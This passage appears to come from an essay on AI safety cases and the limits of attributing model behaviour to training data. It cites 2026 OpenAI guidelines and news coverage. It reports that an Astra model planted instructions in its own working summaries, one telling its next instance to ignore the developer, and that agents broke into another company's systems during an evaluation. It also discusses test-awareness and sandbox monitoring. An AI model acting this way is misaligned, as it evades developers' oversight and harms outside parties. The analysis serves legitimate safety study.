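Even careful direct tests can miss the setting that matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees encountered kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations before restoring limited access. A bound from the earlier tests could have been correct for the prompts in those tests without covering these failures.

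### Do developers' safety cases rely on attribution?

An attribution could be one piece of evidence in a safety case, so it would not have to certify a model alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and AI developers have recently begun to adopt the idea.

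OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This is a doubt about the transfer premise described above.

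*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Under the guidelines, developers should review training data with AI agents and by hand, and track whether models recognize that they are being tested, with thresholds that block training. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) and monitor agents live. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) also includes analysis of earlier runs, alignment evaluations and worst-case stress tests.

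None of these measures uses the separate effects of data and interventions to calculate a bound on future behaviour. Reviewing a data set can remove examples that look harmful, but it does not estimate what the remaining examples will teach the model. Two other recommendations come closer to attribution. Mowshowitz's outline lists finding the root cause as part of investigating a misalignment incident. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), reports a recommendation that developers be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading answers, so that they can remove its effects if necessary. Such a record would show which data came from the misaligned model, but developers would still have to work out what those data had changed, by retraining or some other method.

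OpenAI also does not know the cause of some incidents, and its new reporting framework allows it to publish them before it has established one, Mediafax reports. In one case, an unreleased model from its Astra family wrote instructions unrelated to its task into 27 of its own working summaries, including one telling the next instance of the model to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found no evident reward advantage that would explain this. An argument from known causes could not have accounted for that behaviour in advance.

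In August 2026, OpenAI made an inference from tested to untested conditions. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to collect more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Smaller runs are a sensible precaution and may reveal problems at lower cost, but treating them as evidence about the largest run assumes that behaviour carries over across scales. Comparing runs at several scales could support that assumption. Bounding the largest run's behaviour would also require a limit on how far it can depart from the trend.

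OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company uses different protections at different stages. The company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxes, with no live internet access during frontier training. It adds monitoring because the Hugging Face incident in July, when its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, showed that sandboxes alone were not enough. A sandbox that holds limits the harm from both M and N, so the developer does not need to know which one training has produced. OpenAI's guidelines and practices do not establish what other developers rely on.
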